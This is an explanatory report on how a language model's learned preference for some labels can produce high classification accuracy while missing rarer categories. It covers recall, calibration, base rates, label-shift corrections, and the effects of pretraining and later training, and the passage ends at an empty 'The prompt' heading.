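# Accuracy-bias coupling: how high classification accuracy can conceal skewed confidence in language models

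## What the argument claims

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Companies and researchers now use these models to sort items into categories. For example, a bank routes customer messages by topic, a platform flags abusive posts, and a social scientist codes thousands of survey answers. Accuracy-bias coupling is the claim that a model's strong bias toward some categories can give it a high overall score while also making it miss items in other categories. The argument has several parts, and some may be true even if others are false.

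### How a language model sorts items

The user gives the model an item, usually a piece of text, and a label set, the list of categories the model must choose from. The prompt may also contain definitions of the labels and a few solved examples. The model computes how probable each label is as a continuation of the prompt, and the most probable label becomes its answer. In *Beyond Performance*, a study of ten language models on 279 classification tasks, Reif and Schwartz (2024) formally define the answer as the label y in the label set Y with the largest p(y | x, C), where x is the item and C is the rest of the prompt.

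A language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, so most of it may go to words that are not labels. Lin and You (2024), in *COBias and Debias*, keep only the probabilities of the label words and rescale them to add up to 1. If a model assigns 0.30 to "sports", 0.10 to "business" and 0.60 to other words, the rescaled probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the answer is "sports". Later sections use "probability mass" to mean the probability a model spreads over all categories, including those it does not choose, such as the 0.25 for "business" here. When a service returns only text, the user sees the chosen label but not the probabilities.

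A label's probability depends partly on the item and partly on how strongly the model favoured that label before reading the item. The second part is the label prior, which Reif and Schwartz call label bias. Researchers at Caltech raise a related question about content moderation: when a model calls a post "toxic", does it apply the definition in the prompt or one it had already learned? A learned definition is not itself a label prior, because a model could apply it without favouring any label, but neither comes from the user's instructions.

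### An example with 1,000 items

Suppose a test contains 1,000 items, of which 800 belong to category A, 150 to B and 50 to C. These shares (80%, 15% and 5%) are the test mix. The model answers as follows.

| True category | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (800 items) | 784 | 16 | 0 | 98% |
| B (150 items) | 30 | 120 | 0 | 80% |
| C (50 items) | 35 | 15 | 0 | 0% |

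Accuracy is the share of all items that the model labels correctly. Here it gets 784 + 120 = 904 right, so accuracy is 90.4%. Recall is the fraction of one category's items that the model assigns to that category. The model never predicts C, so its recall for C is 0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls, (98 + 80 + 0) / 3 = 59.3%.

The two averages differ so much because accuracy weights each recall by the category's share of the test. C makes up 5% of the items, so getting every C item wrong lowers accuracy by only five points. By comparison, a rule that always answers A scores 80% on accuracy and 33.3% on balanced accuracy. The model's extra 10.4 points all come from B.

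Real results can look worse than this. Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb (2026), in *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues*, gave two models the problem-solving dialogues of 153 students and asked for each student's learning style, which a questionnaire had already recorded. On one dimension the questionnaire had put 114 students down as "Sensing" and 39 as "Intuitive". With solved examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o found 112 of the 114 Sensing students and none of the 39 Intuitive ones. Its accuracy was 73%, slightly below the 74.5% that anyone would get by answering "Sensing" every time, and its balanced accuracy was 49%. (Short dialogues may simply hold few clues to a questionnaire score, in which case the model had little to go on except its prior.)

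Balanced accuracy is the usual remedy. *RELIC* (2025), a benchmark in which models judge whether strings belong to a formal language, uses it because it penalises a model that leans towards one answer. But balanced accuracy is an average of the recall for each class, so it can hide a low recall in one of them. Lin and You report a test in which Meta's Llama-2-13B classified 5,000 news stories, split almost equally among four categories. The model correctly identified 98% of the sports stories, 97% of business, 85% of world news and 19% of technology. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are both about 75%, because the categories are almost equally common, and only the recall for each category shows that the model missed most of the technology stories.

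### Confidence and calibration

Recall depends on which label the model predicts. The argument also covers how much probability the model assigns to each label, which requires two more terms.

Confidence is the probability a model gives its chosen answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, describe several ways to obtain it besides reading the label probabilities. A researcher can ask the model to state its confidence, ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or train a separate predictor on the model's internal states. These methods can give different numbers, and Yax and colleagues note that earlier work found that such estimates matched actual performance poorly.

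Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are right. In a small company test, *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) ran a model called Jev on customer messages with 77 possible topics. Jev was close to calibrated at a confidence of 1.0, where 97.5% of its answers were right, but overconfident between 0.6 and 0.7, where only 44% were right.

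A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated within each category. Suppose it gives 80% confidence to 100 answers of "A" and 100 answers of "B", and 90 of the A answers and 70 of the B answers are right. Overall, 160 of 200 answers are right, which matches the 80% confidence, but the model is underconfident about A and overconfident about B.

Reif and Schwartz, like many who study label priors, also use "calibration" to mean a procedure that adjusts a model's label probabilities to remove a tilt. In this report, the word always means the property.

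### Three claims in one argument

The argument for accuracy-bias coupling contains three claims, and each can be true or false separately:

1. **Accuracy follows the prior.** The model is most accurate on the categories with the strongest label prior.
2. **Other categories get too little probability.** This holds even where the labels look right.
3. **One cause produces both.** A strong learned preference for some categories explains the high accuracy and the neglect.

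The word "coupling" fits only the claim that high accuracy and neglect have a common cause. A model might do well on A because A items are easy and badly on C because the definition of C is vague. High accuracy and neglect would then appear in the same table but have separate causes.

To show that accuracy follows the prior, a researcher must measure the prior separately from accuracy. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because the model's high accuracy on A is explained by a preference for A that was itself inferred from that accuracy. Reif and Schwartz describe a method, devised by earlier researchers, that replaces the item with a blank such as "N/A" and records which labels still get the most probability. If the model in the 1,000-item example favoured C on blank items, its failure on C would need some other explanation.

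Knowing the mix of classes in the test set does not replace this measurement. On another dimension in the study by Zamanifard and colleagues, the students were almost evenly split, with 80 "Active" and 73 "Reflective". Without solved examples, GPT-4o correctly identified 65 of the 73 Reflective students but only 23 of the 80 Active ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly identified 78 of the 80 Active students but only 3 of the 73 Reflective ones. Both models read the same dialogues, so the test mix cannot explain why they leaned in opposite directions. Leaning did not improve their accuracy much either, which was 58% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini.

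Calibration provides a standard for the claim that a category gets too little probability. If a model gives B a probability of 0.55 on a group of items, and 90% of those items turn out to be B, then B gets too little, even though the model predicts B every time and is 90% accurate on that group. Reif and Schwartz call this a hidden bias: performance looks balanced across categories, but the skew could produce wrong labels on harder items. They also point out the reverse case, in which a slight average skew, say 55% to 45%, leads the model to predict the same label every time. In the extreme case, exclusion, a category consistently gets so little probability on its own items that the model rarely or never predicts it. The table above doesn't show how much probability C received. C may have been a close second on all 50 items or had almost no probability on any of them.

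Some direct evidence shows that confidence can be uneven even when accuracy is not. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) tested models on picking the larger of two numbers. Four models were right at least 99.9% of the time, but the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer was reliably wider, at matched distances, when the two numbers had different numbers of digits. The difference is between kinds of item, not between labels, so the result shows that the pattern is possible but leaves open how often label priors produce it.

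The common cause is the hardest of the three to establish, because a preference has rivals. Zhao, Yang and Chen (2025), in *Debiasing the Fine-Grained Classification Task in LLMs with Bias-Aware PEFT*, separate two faults that both lower a category's recall. In one, the model gives more probability to labels that are common words, such as "anger" and "joy", than to rarer ones such as "pessimism". In the other, it cannot tell whether a label applies: for "anticipation" and "trust", Google's Gemma 2 gave nearly identical scores to texts that expressed the emotion and texts that did not. A preference explains only the former. (Zhao and colleagues trace both faults to errors that build up inside the network from its middle layers onwards, so they may share an origin even though they are different failures.)

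One can test for a common cause by weakening only the preference and seeing what else changes. Lin and You's work on the news stories comes close to such a test. They multiplied each label's probability by a fixed weight, chosen using labelled examples, without changing the model itself. Recall on technology rose from 19% to 84%, and recall on business fell from 97% to 85%. Evidently, the model could already tell most technology stories from business stories, and its preference for "business" had raised recall on business and lowered it on technology. This fits the argument well, but overall accuracy also rose, from about 75% to 88%. The preference had therefore been reducing accuracy, whereas full coupling requires that it contribute to the high score.

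An older result fits that last requirement better, though it isn't about language models. In *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, Cunningham and Delany (2020) trained decision trees to predict whether offenders would reoffend. Decision trees classify cases by a sequence of simple questions. A small tree was more accurate on new cases than a very large one, but it also under-predicted reoffending by more, because it had limited capacity to pick up rarer patterns.

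### What "bias" means here

In this argument, bias means that the model gives some categories too much probability and others too little. The term implies no moral judgement and applies even to harmless categories such as sports and business.

In everyday discussion of AI, "bias" mostly means social prejudice. The British government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, describes bias as the systematic favouring of certain groups, perspectives or outcomes, and focuses mainly on stereotypes about demographic groups. The two senses overlap when the categories are groups of people, or when a model neglects a category that would have led to someone getting help. In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) define bias broadly enough to cover both senses, as the violation of a "contextually relevant symmetry standard", and ask separately whether a given asymmetry makes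 a system inaccurate, unfair or faulty in its procedure. They also use "label bias" for the moods and cultural habits of annotators, which are unrelated to a model's label prior.

Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, uses "bias" in a sense closer to the one used here. He begins with a value-free definition, under which a system is more biased the less its output probabilities change when it takes the input into account. A system that ignores its input is infinitely biased. This definition doesn't measure which outputs the system favors. For example, a model that gave A, B and C a probability of one third each for every item would be infinitely biased by Resnik's measure but would favor none of them.

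Statisticians use "bias" in other senses. In the "bias-variance trade-off", bias is the error that remains on average when one trains the same kind of model on many samples, typically because the model is too simple for the pattern. Variance is how much its predictions change from sample to sample. Bias can also mean the distance between an estimate and the true value. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) uses it that way in a study that predicts people's race from names and addresses. Adding Gemini's answers to a calibrated version of the standard method raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4%, but every such combination misjudged the gaps in party and age between White and Black people by more than the original method had. This kind of error in group estimates is different from a model neglecting a category.

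### The status of the phrase

Searches of arXiv, PubMed, news sites and the wider web found no paper that uses the phrase "accuracy-bias coupling", so it has no known author and no agreed definition outside the argument above. The nearest named idea is Lin and You's "Contextual Oddity Bias" (COBias), the average difference in recall over all pairs of categories. It measures how uneven a classifier is but doesn't show whether the unevenness and the high accuracy have the same source.

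Psychologists who study how people perceive one another have long treated accuracy and bias as two separate quantities. *Understanding the Links Between Perceiving Gratitude and Romantic Relationship Satisfaction* gives an example in which three people rate their partners' gratitude at 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale, while the partners rate themselves at 5, 6 and 7. The guesses track the differences between partners perfectly, but each is one point too low. In this framework, accuracy and bias can be independent or correlated depending on the circumstances, so researchers have to test the relationship in their data.

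## How one preference produces both right answers and missed categories

Full coupling requires a label prior that raises a model's accuracy while lowering its recall for some category. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, explains how one prior can do both. A two-category example then shows how large each effect is and when a stronger prior stops improving accuracy.

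### Evidence plus prior

Odds are a ratio of two probabilities. If category A has a probability of 0.9 and category B has 0.1, the odds on A are 9 to 1. Bayes' rule takes the odds before anyone has read the item and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common such an item is in A than in B. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log-odds of A = evidence in the item + label prior

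The model adds its prior to the evidence from each item and answers A when the sum is above zero. A prior in favour of A raises every item's score by the same amount, so A items with weak evidence get the right label and B items with weak evidence get the wrong one.

Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, apply the same split to a language model. A label's probability given the instructions and the item equals its probability given the instructions alone, multiplied by a likelihood ratio for the item. They point out that the class a model leans towards may not be the most likely one for the task, since a short instruction cannot fully describe the task. However, a language model's answers with and without the item need not satisfy Bayes' rule, and they describe the simplest version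 of their correction as a heuristic.

### One number, two recalls

Suppose the evidence for each item is a single number x, normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of +1 for A items and −1 for B items. The log of the likelihood ratio is then [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2, which simplifies to 2x. If b is the label prior in log-odds, the model answers A when 2x + b > 0, that is, when x > −b/2.

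Recall is Φ(1 + b/2) for A and Φ(1 − b/2) for B, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Because b is added in one formula and subtracted in the other, any change in b that raises recall on A lowers it on B.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of categories in the test. The table gives accuracy for a test in which 90% of the items are A and for one with equal numbers of each category. The value ln 9, about 2.2, corresponds to prior odds of 9 to 1.

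| Label prior b | Recall on A | Recall on B | Accuracy, 90% A | Accuracy, 50% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| ln 9 | 98.2% | 46.1% | 93.0% | 72.1% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 15.9% | 91.5% | 57.9% |
| 6 | 100.0% | 2.3% | 90.2% | 51.1% |

In a sample of 1,000 items from the 90:10 mix, raising b from 0 to ln 9 corrects 127 A items but causes errors on 38 B items. This one change therefore raises accuracy by almost nine points and nearly halves recall on B. Raising b again, from ln 9 to 4, corrects only 15 more A items and causes errors on 30 more B items. Accuracy falls by just 1.5 points, although the model now misses about two thirds of the B items it had still been classifying correctly.

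The effect of the preference depends on the base rate, the share of each category in the population the items come from. With nine A items for every B item, a prior of ln 9 makes the model's probabilities correct, and picking the more probable label then produces fewer errors than any other rule based on the same evidence. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) gives the standard proof and a corollary that such a classifier's accuracy is at least the share of the most common category, here 90%.

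As b grows, the model comes closer to answering A every time, which is still right for 90% of the items. Too strong a prior therefore never puts accuracy more than three points below its peak in this example, whereas having no prior puts it nearly nine points below. A model can score 91.5% on either side of the peak, but it finds 16% of the B items with b = 4 and 66% with b = 1.15.

Ordinary classifiers show something similar. Cunningham and Delany trained two models to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, one built from 5 decision trees and the other from 50. Their accuracies were 85% and 86%. In the data 11% of women earned that much, but the smaller model predicted it for only 6% of them, a worse shortfall than the larger model's. (Cunningham and Delany varied the models' capacity and not their priors, so the result shows only that accuracy can stay flat while the skew changes.)

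Learned priors sometimes overshoot the base rate. In *Prior2Posterior*, Bhat, More and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on data in which some categories were far more common than others. The prior they recovered from a trained model's probabilities was higher than the true frequencies for the common categories and lower for the rest.

On the even mix, the base rate corresponds to b = 0, and any other value lowers accuracy, by 12 points at b = ln 9 and by 26 at b = 4. The recalls on A and B are the same as before, because neither the model nor its way of reading items has changed. This helps to explain Lin and You's result with the news stories. The categories were almost equally common, so the model's strong preference didn't match the base rate, and weakening it could raise accuracy.

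### The base-rate objection

A defender of the model can reply that b = ln 9 is not a bias, because if nine items in ten are A, then A is the better guess for a doubtful item.

This maximises accuracy on that mix. An item with x = −1 is the most typical B item, and its evidence favours B by about 7.4 to 1, yet the model with b = ln 9 gives A a probability of 55% and answers A. A items are so much more common than B items that 55% of all items with x = −1 really are A, even though that value is unusual for A.

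Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) make the same concession about individual words in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. In a well-known set of sentence pairs for training models to recognise contradiction, 2,368 of the 2,381 training pairs containing the word "nobody" are labelled "contradiction". If accuracy were the only goal, a model would be justified in relying heavily on the word. Serrano and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone cannot measure such a bias, so they compare accuracy on items with the usual label against accuracy on items with an unusual one.

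The objection justifies only a prior equal to the base rate. Even with that prior (b = ln 9), the model mislabels 54 of every 100 B items. Distinguishing a sound prior from a distorted one requires checking the probability mass on B as well as the labels. The figures for the 90:10 mix are as follows.

| Label prior b | True share of B | Average probability mass on B | Share of items labelled B |
|---|---|---|---|
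| 0 | 10% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| ln 9 | 10% | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 10% | 3.5% | 1.7% |

At b = ln 9 the model is perfectly calibrated. It gives B exactly 10% of its probability mass but predicts B for only 6.2% of the items. The predicted-share ratio, which is how often a model predicts a category divided by how often the category occurs, is 0.62. B is underpredicted because the model reports only its top label, so the 45% probability it gives B on an item with x = −1, for example, is not counted.

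At b = 4, the prior itself is wrong. The mass on B has fallen to 3.5%, about a third of what it should be, and picking the top label then halves it. Correcting the prior would restore the missing mass, but some of the loss from picking the top label would remain.

### What picking the top label costs

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, used the same pair of bell curves to derive a formula for the second kind of loss. It depends on the base rate and the distance between the two means. With a 90% base rate and means two standard deviations apart, as above, the best possible classifier predicts the common category 3.8 percentage points more often than it occurs. Leino and colleagues call this excess "unavoidable", in the sense that any attempt to reduce it lowers accuracy. The excess disappears when the two categories are equally common.

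The excess grows quickly as the evidence weakens. If 75% of items are A and the means are only half a standard deviation apart, the formula implies that an ideal classifier predicts B for about 1% of items, although B makes up a quarter of them. B is then almost excluded from the predicted labels, even though the classifier's prior matches the base rate exactly. Leino and colleagues also tried the formula on a real diabetes dataset, where 66% of the cases belonged to the larger class. A simple classifier over-predicted that class by 8 percentage points, and the formula gives just under 9.

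Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, proved a more general result that does not assume bell curves. If a classifier is calibrated, picking the top label over-predicts any category by at most the average probability that the classifier assigns to wrong answers. A classifier that is never uncertain has no such skew, while one with no information beyond the base rates gives every item the most common label. In the two-category example, the limit is 10.6 points, well above the actual over-prediction of 3.8 points.

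Dong and colleagues also measured the effect in a commercial file of American voters. The file's vendor estimates each person's race or ethnicity and records the most probable group. In North Carolina, where voters state their own race when they register, the file listed 28.2% fewer African-American voters than the registration records. They attribute 16.3 points of that gap to poor calibration and 11.9 to picking the top label. Better calibration alone would therefore have closed only part of the gap.

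Dong and colleagues removed most of the undercount caused by giving each voter the most probable label. They chose labels for all the voters jointly, so that the number in each group matched the total probability the model had given to that group. Accuracy in North Carolina fell only from 84.4% to 84.1%. Drawing each voter's label at random according to the probabilities also matched the totals, but cut accuracy to 77.6%. Keeping only labels with at least 80% probability, a common precaution, made the undercount worse and left about a third of voters unlabeled.

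The same repair works in the two-category example. Moving the cut-off until the model labels exactly 10% of the items as B raises its recall on B from 46% to 61% and lowers accuracy from 93.0% to 92.2%. Someone who cares at all about finding B items would probably accept that trade. Leino and colleagues are right that removing the excess lowers accuracy, but the loss can be very small.

### When the population changes

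A base rate is specific to a population and can change when the population does. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank that sorts its incoming messages automatically. One message in ten was a complaint when the bank set up the system, but after a service outage, four in ten are complaints. Each kind of message still reads as it did before, and only the proportions have changed.

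Statisticians call this prior shift or label shift. If complaints are category B in the example above, the accuracy of a model that keeps b = ln 9 drops from 93.0% to 77.4%. A model with the right prior for the new mix, b = ln 1.5, would score 84.6%, so keeping the prior that was right for the old mix lowers accuracy by about seven points.

The remedy follows from Bayes' rule. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker describe it for a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people, although few people in the population are sick. The correction multiplies each category's probability by its share of the population, divides by its share of the study, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In log-odds, this replaces the old b with a new one and leaves the evidence unchanged.

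Often nobody knows the new shares. Saerens and colleagues estimate them by correcting every item's probabilities using the current estimate of the shares, averaging the corrected probabilities to get a better estimate, and repeating until the estimate stops changing. They trained a small neural network on an even mix of two artificial categories and tested it on a mix in which one category made up 10%. The network was right 90.1% of the time without correction, 94.0% with the true shares, and 93.6% with the estimated shares, even though the method had put the 10% category at 14.7%. When the mix had not changed, the method made almost no difference.

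All this assumes that items within each category still look the same. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) includes that assumption in its definition of label shift. An outage may well break it, because angry customers could start to complain in new words, and then changing the prior is not enough. Where the assumption holds, the damage may be modest. Iqbal and colleagues resampled five test sets to simulate many category mixes. For the models they tested, including Jev, the shifts mattered less than the calibration errors those models already had.

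### Taking the prior out

Logit adjustment applies the same formula with an even mix as the target. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) subtract the logarithm of each category's base rate from its logit, the model's raw score before scores are converted to probabilities. They show that, if the original probabilities are correct, this gives the best possible balanced accuracy, because the model then picks the category under which the item is most likely, regardless of how rare that category is.

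In the two-category example, the adjustment moves the model from the second row of the first table to the top row. This raises balanced accuracy, which equals accuracy on the even mix, from 72.1% to 84.1%, but lowers accuracy on the 90:10 mix from 93.0% to 84.1%. Menon and colleagues tested the adjustment on images in ten categories, with the most common category 100 times as frequent as the rarest. The average error per category fell from 27.2% to 22.6%.

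The method depends partly on calibration, which is hard to get from a language model. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) treats calibration as a condition for unbiased results. Menon and colleagues suggest calibrating the probabilities first, since those of neural networks are often poorly calibrated.

The other is knowing which prior to subtract. For a classifier trained on labelled examples, Bhat and colleagues got better results with the prior the model had learned than with the obvious candidate, each category's share of the training examples. On a 100-category image test with equal numbers per category, accuracy was 43.4% without correction, 48.7% after correcting with the training shares and 49.6% with the learned prior.

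A language model used without task-specific training has no such shares to start from. Estienne et al. and Iqbal et al. therefore estimate its prior by averaging its predicted probabilities over unlabelled items. If the model is calibrated, that average equals the true mix. But as Iqbal et al. note, the average can match the true mix even when the probabilities for individual items are wrong. The average also depends on the items as well as the prior. With b = 4, the prior alone would give B 1.8%, but the average over the 90:10 mix is 3.5%, so treating the average as the prior would underestimate the tilt.

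Even so, a large gap between the average and the true mix is informative. Iqbal and colleagues measured it as the amount of probability that would have to move from some labels to others to make the two agree. For models without task training, it was at most 3.3% on one set of requests to sort by topic, but between 17% and 38% on financial news to sort by sentiment. On the second task the models' priors cannot be defended as base rates. (Changing the prior has a limit, too: a label to which the model gives a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever one multiplies it by.)

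### Unequal costs and rare categories

Accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose instead that missing a B item does nine times as much harm as labelling an A item B, as might be true if B messages report fraud. The rule that minimizes total harm then answers A only when the log-odds of A exceed ln 9. In the 90:10 mix, this requirement exactly cancels the base rate, so the cut-off is the same as it would be with no prior. The model's accuracy falls from 93.0% to 84.1%, but the total harm from its errors per 1,000 items falls from roughly 500 units to under 290. The model can keep its prior of ln 9 because its probabilities were right and only the rule for acting on them had to change. Menon and colleagues note that logit adjustment extends in the same way to errors that differ in harm.

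A researcher who wants to count how often a category appears may care little about any single label, as long as the errors cancel out. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) looked for mentions of 19 values, such as security and achievement, in 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. Their classifier found 39% fewer mentions than expert readers had with the usual cut-off of 0.5, and 28% more with a cut-off tuned for the field's standard score. They came within 1% of the experts' total, with the same standard score, by choosing cut-offs that made the classifier assign each value as often as the experts had in a separate sample. Labels from Google's Gemma-2-9B, the best language model they tried, gave totals that were off by 54% to 86%.

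Anyone who knows the error rates can also correct the count afterwards. In the two-category example with b = ln 9, the model labels 1.8% of the A items and 46.1% of the B items as B, which comes to 6.2% of all items. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 1.8% from this total and dividing by the difference between the two labelling rates gives (6.2 − 1.8) / (46.1 − 1.8), which recovers the true 10%.

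The correction fails when error rates differ between the groups being compared. Yeste and Rosso found that it inflated some differences between manifestos and news by up to 3.9 times. Missing answers are also a problem. In *Who Gets Counted?*, 95.8% of the voters whom the language model Haiku labelled Black were Black, but it answered "Unknown" for others, and no single correction of this kind could remove the resulting selection bias.

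With very rare categories, the error in the count can even reverse direction, so that a model over-counts a category while still missing some of its items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a kind of banned post that makes up 0.1% of a platform's content. A language model that finds 90% of these posts and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the others reports almost twice the true share, because about half of the posts it flags are not violations. A predicted-share ratio above 1 therefore does not rule out neglect.

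## Where the preference comes from in a language model

A language model's label prior begins in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Later training changes this prior, and the prompt shifts it again for each task. The output layer then turns the model's internal state into probabilities, and the layer's geometry can in principle make some answers impossible.

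### Pretraining

Training repeatedly adjusts a language model to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in a passage. After trillions of words, the model is more likely to output common words and combinations than rare ones. Training is meant to produce this preference, but it also affects tasks in which frequency should not matter.

The best-known evidence comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024). *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and four other models on 11 tasks. In one, the model had to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The same rule works for any sentence, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the hidden sentence was probable and only 13% when it was improbable. When the task was to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. McCoy and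 colleagues claim only that improbable outputs are harder for a model, not impossible.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same group repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons step by step before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The group also compared common tasks with rare ones, such as sorting words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. o1 sorted about equally well in both orders when the lists were easier, but did worse in reverse order when they were harder. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and o1, so the exact figures are out of date, but the sorting result still shows that an easy test can fail to reveal a preference.

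More recently, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) measured a label prior directly in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which of 26 possible shifts had produced each one. Random letters contain no evidence for any shift, so an unbiased model would favour none, but all three models clearly favoured some shifts over others. Google's Gemma 3 models concentrated their probability on a few small shifts, and one of them mostly on a single shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts.

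The names of the labels matter too. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) compared how common each label's name was with how often GPT-3 predicted that label on a topic-sorting task. The correlation was 0.67, which is substantial but leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

Companies rarely publish their training text, which makes it hard to trace a preference to its source. OLMo 7B is an exception. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, searched its training text for 220 occupations and counted the male and female words that appeared in the same sentences. Female words were the more common for only 28 occupations. They then had OLMo write about people in each job. The share of women in its texts closely followed the training text from job to job, and was slightly lower overall. Versions with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests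 and good responses, were less skewed but kept the stereotyped pattern. (The original model completed sentences while the tuned versions answered questions, so the prompts may explain part of the difference.)

A correlation like this doesn't prove that pretraining is the cause. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this by tuning each of two pretrained models on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. The tuned models were scored on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Cognitive biases are not the same as label priors. The experiment also used a form of tuning that takes less compute and may leave more of the original model intact, but fully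 tuned versions of two other models supported the same conclusion.

### Later training

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, can strengthen a preference that usually leads to the right answer. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) studies the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "X talks to Y" follows from "X whispers to Y", but not the reverse. General verbs such as "talk" are more common than specific ones such as "whisper", so a model can often get the answer right by checking which sentence has the more common verb.

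The test set is split into pairs that fit this pattern and pairs that reverse it. The table gives each model's score before and after fine-tuning. The score measures how well the model ranks pairs where the second sentence follows from the first above pairs where it does not.

| Model | Usual pattern, before | Usual pattern, after | Reversed pattern, before | Reversed pattern, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
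| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Almost all of the improvement was on pairs that fit the pattern. A test made up mostly of such pairs would show improvement even though the model's performance on other pairs had hardly changed. This is close to what we would expect from the coupling argument, except that the preference here depends on the words in each item. A label prior is the same for every item, so it can't change how the items rank.

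Later training also affects how a model spreads its probability. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, studied tasks in which several labels can apply to the same text, such as a tweet that is both angry and sad. They had Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) write labels one after another, and recorded the probability of every label at each step.

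At each step, the models tended to suppress all but one label, even when a tweet expressed two emotions, such as anger and sadness. The label that a model wrote second usually had almost no probability at the first step. On tweets with 11 possible emotions, the second most probable label at the first step was not the next one written in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. In most of those cases, the model never wrote that label.

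The concentration was stronger in larger models and after further training. On the tweets, the top label typically had about 40% of the probability in the 8-billion-parameter model before tuning, and close to 100% in the 70-billion-parameter model after it. Ma and colleagues report that both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) amplify the effect. But they mostly compared models before and after all the later training, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed on its own. They also tested only Llama models.

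However, larger models ranked the labels better. When a model did eventually write its runner-up label, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model wrote it next 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for the 8-billion-parameter one. A near-zero probability from a large model is therefore weak evidence that a label doesn't fit, and the label's rank may be more informative.

A calculation shows why reinforcement learning might concentrate probability on one label. Suppose that A is the right label for 70% of a group of messages and B for the other 30%, and that nothing in the messages tells them apart. Pretraining scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, so the model gets the best average score by giving A exactly 70%. Suppose reinforcement learning instead gives one point for each right answer. A model that answers A with probability q then earns 0.7q + 0.3(1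 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q points on average, which is highest when q = 1, so training pushes the probability of B towards zero. If the model draws its answers at random from its probabilities, the same change that eliminates B raises accuracy from 58% to 70%. If the user always takes the top label, accuracy stays at 70% while the probabilities get worse.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward makes a model settle on a few outputs, even when others are just as good. Consistent with this, *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning steadily concentrated the probabilities for the first word of an answer. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more concentrated probabilities were worse calibrated.

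Training can concentrate probability on a model's top label without tilting the model towards particular labels. Suppose training squares the odds on every item, so that 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. The probability of the second label drops from 25% to 10%, but the top label stays the same on every item, and so do accuracy and recall. Concentration of this kind can explain why a category gets too little probability, but not why the model misses items in that category. Concentration and tilt can even move in opposite directions. *RBCorr* (2026), a study of how often models choose each answer option, found that larger and instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly.

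Suppression may also depend on how a model learns to answer. *Koa-decision* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to divide its probability among all the labels that apply, so that a single step gives a probability for each.

### The prompt

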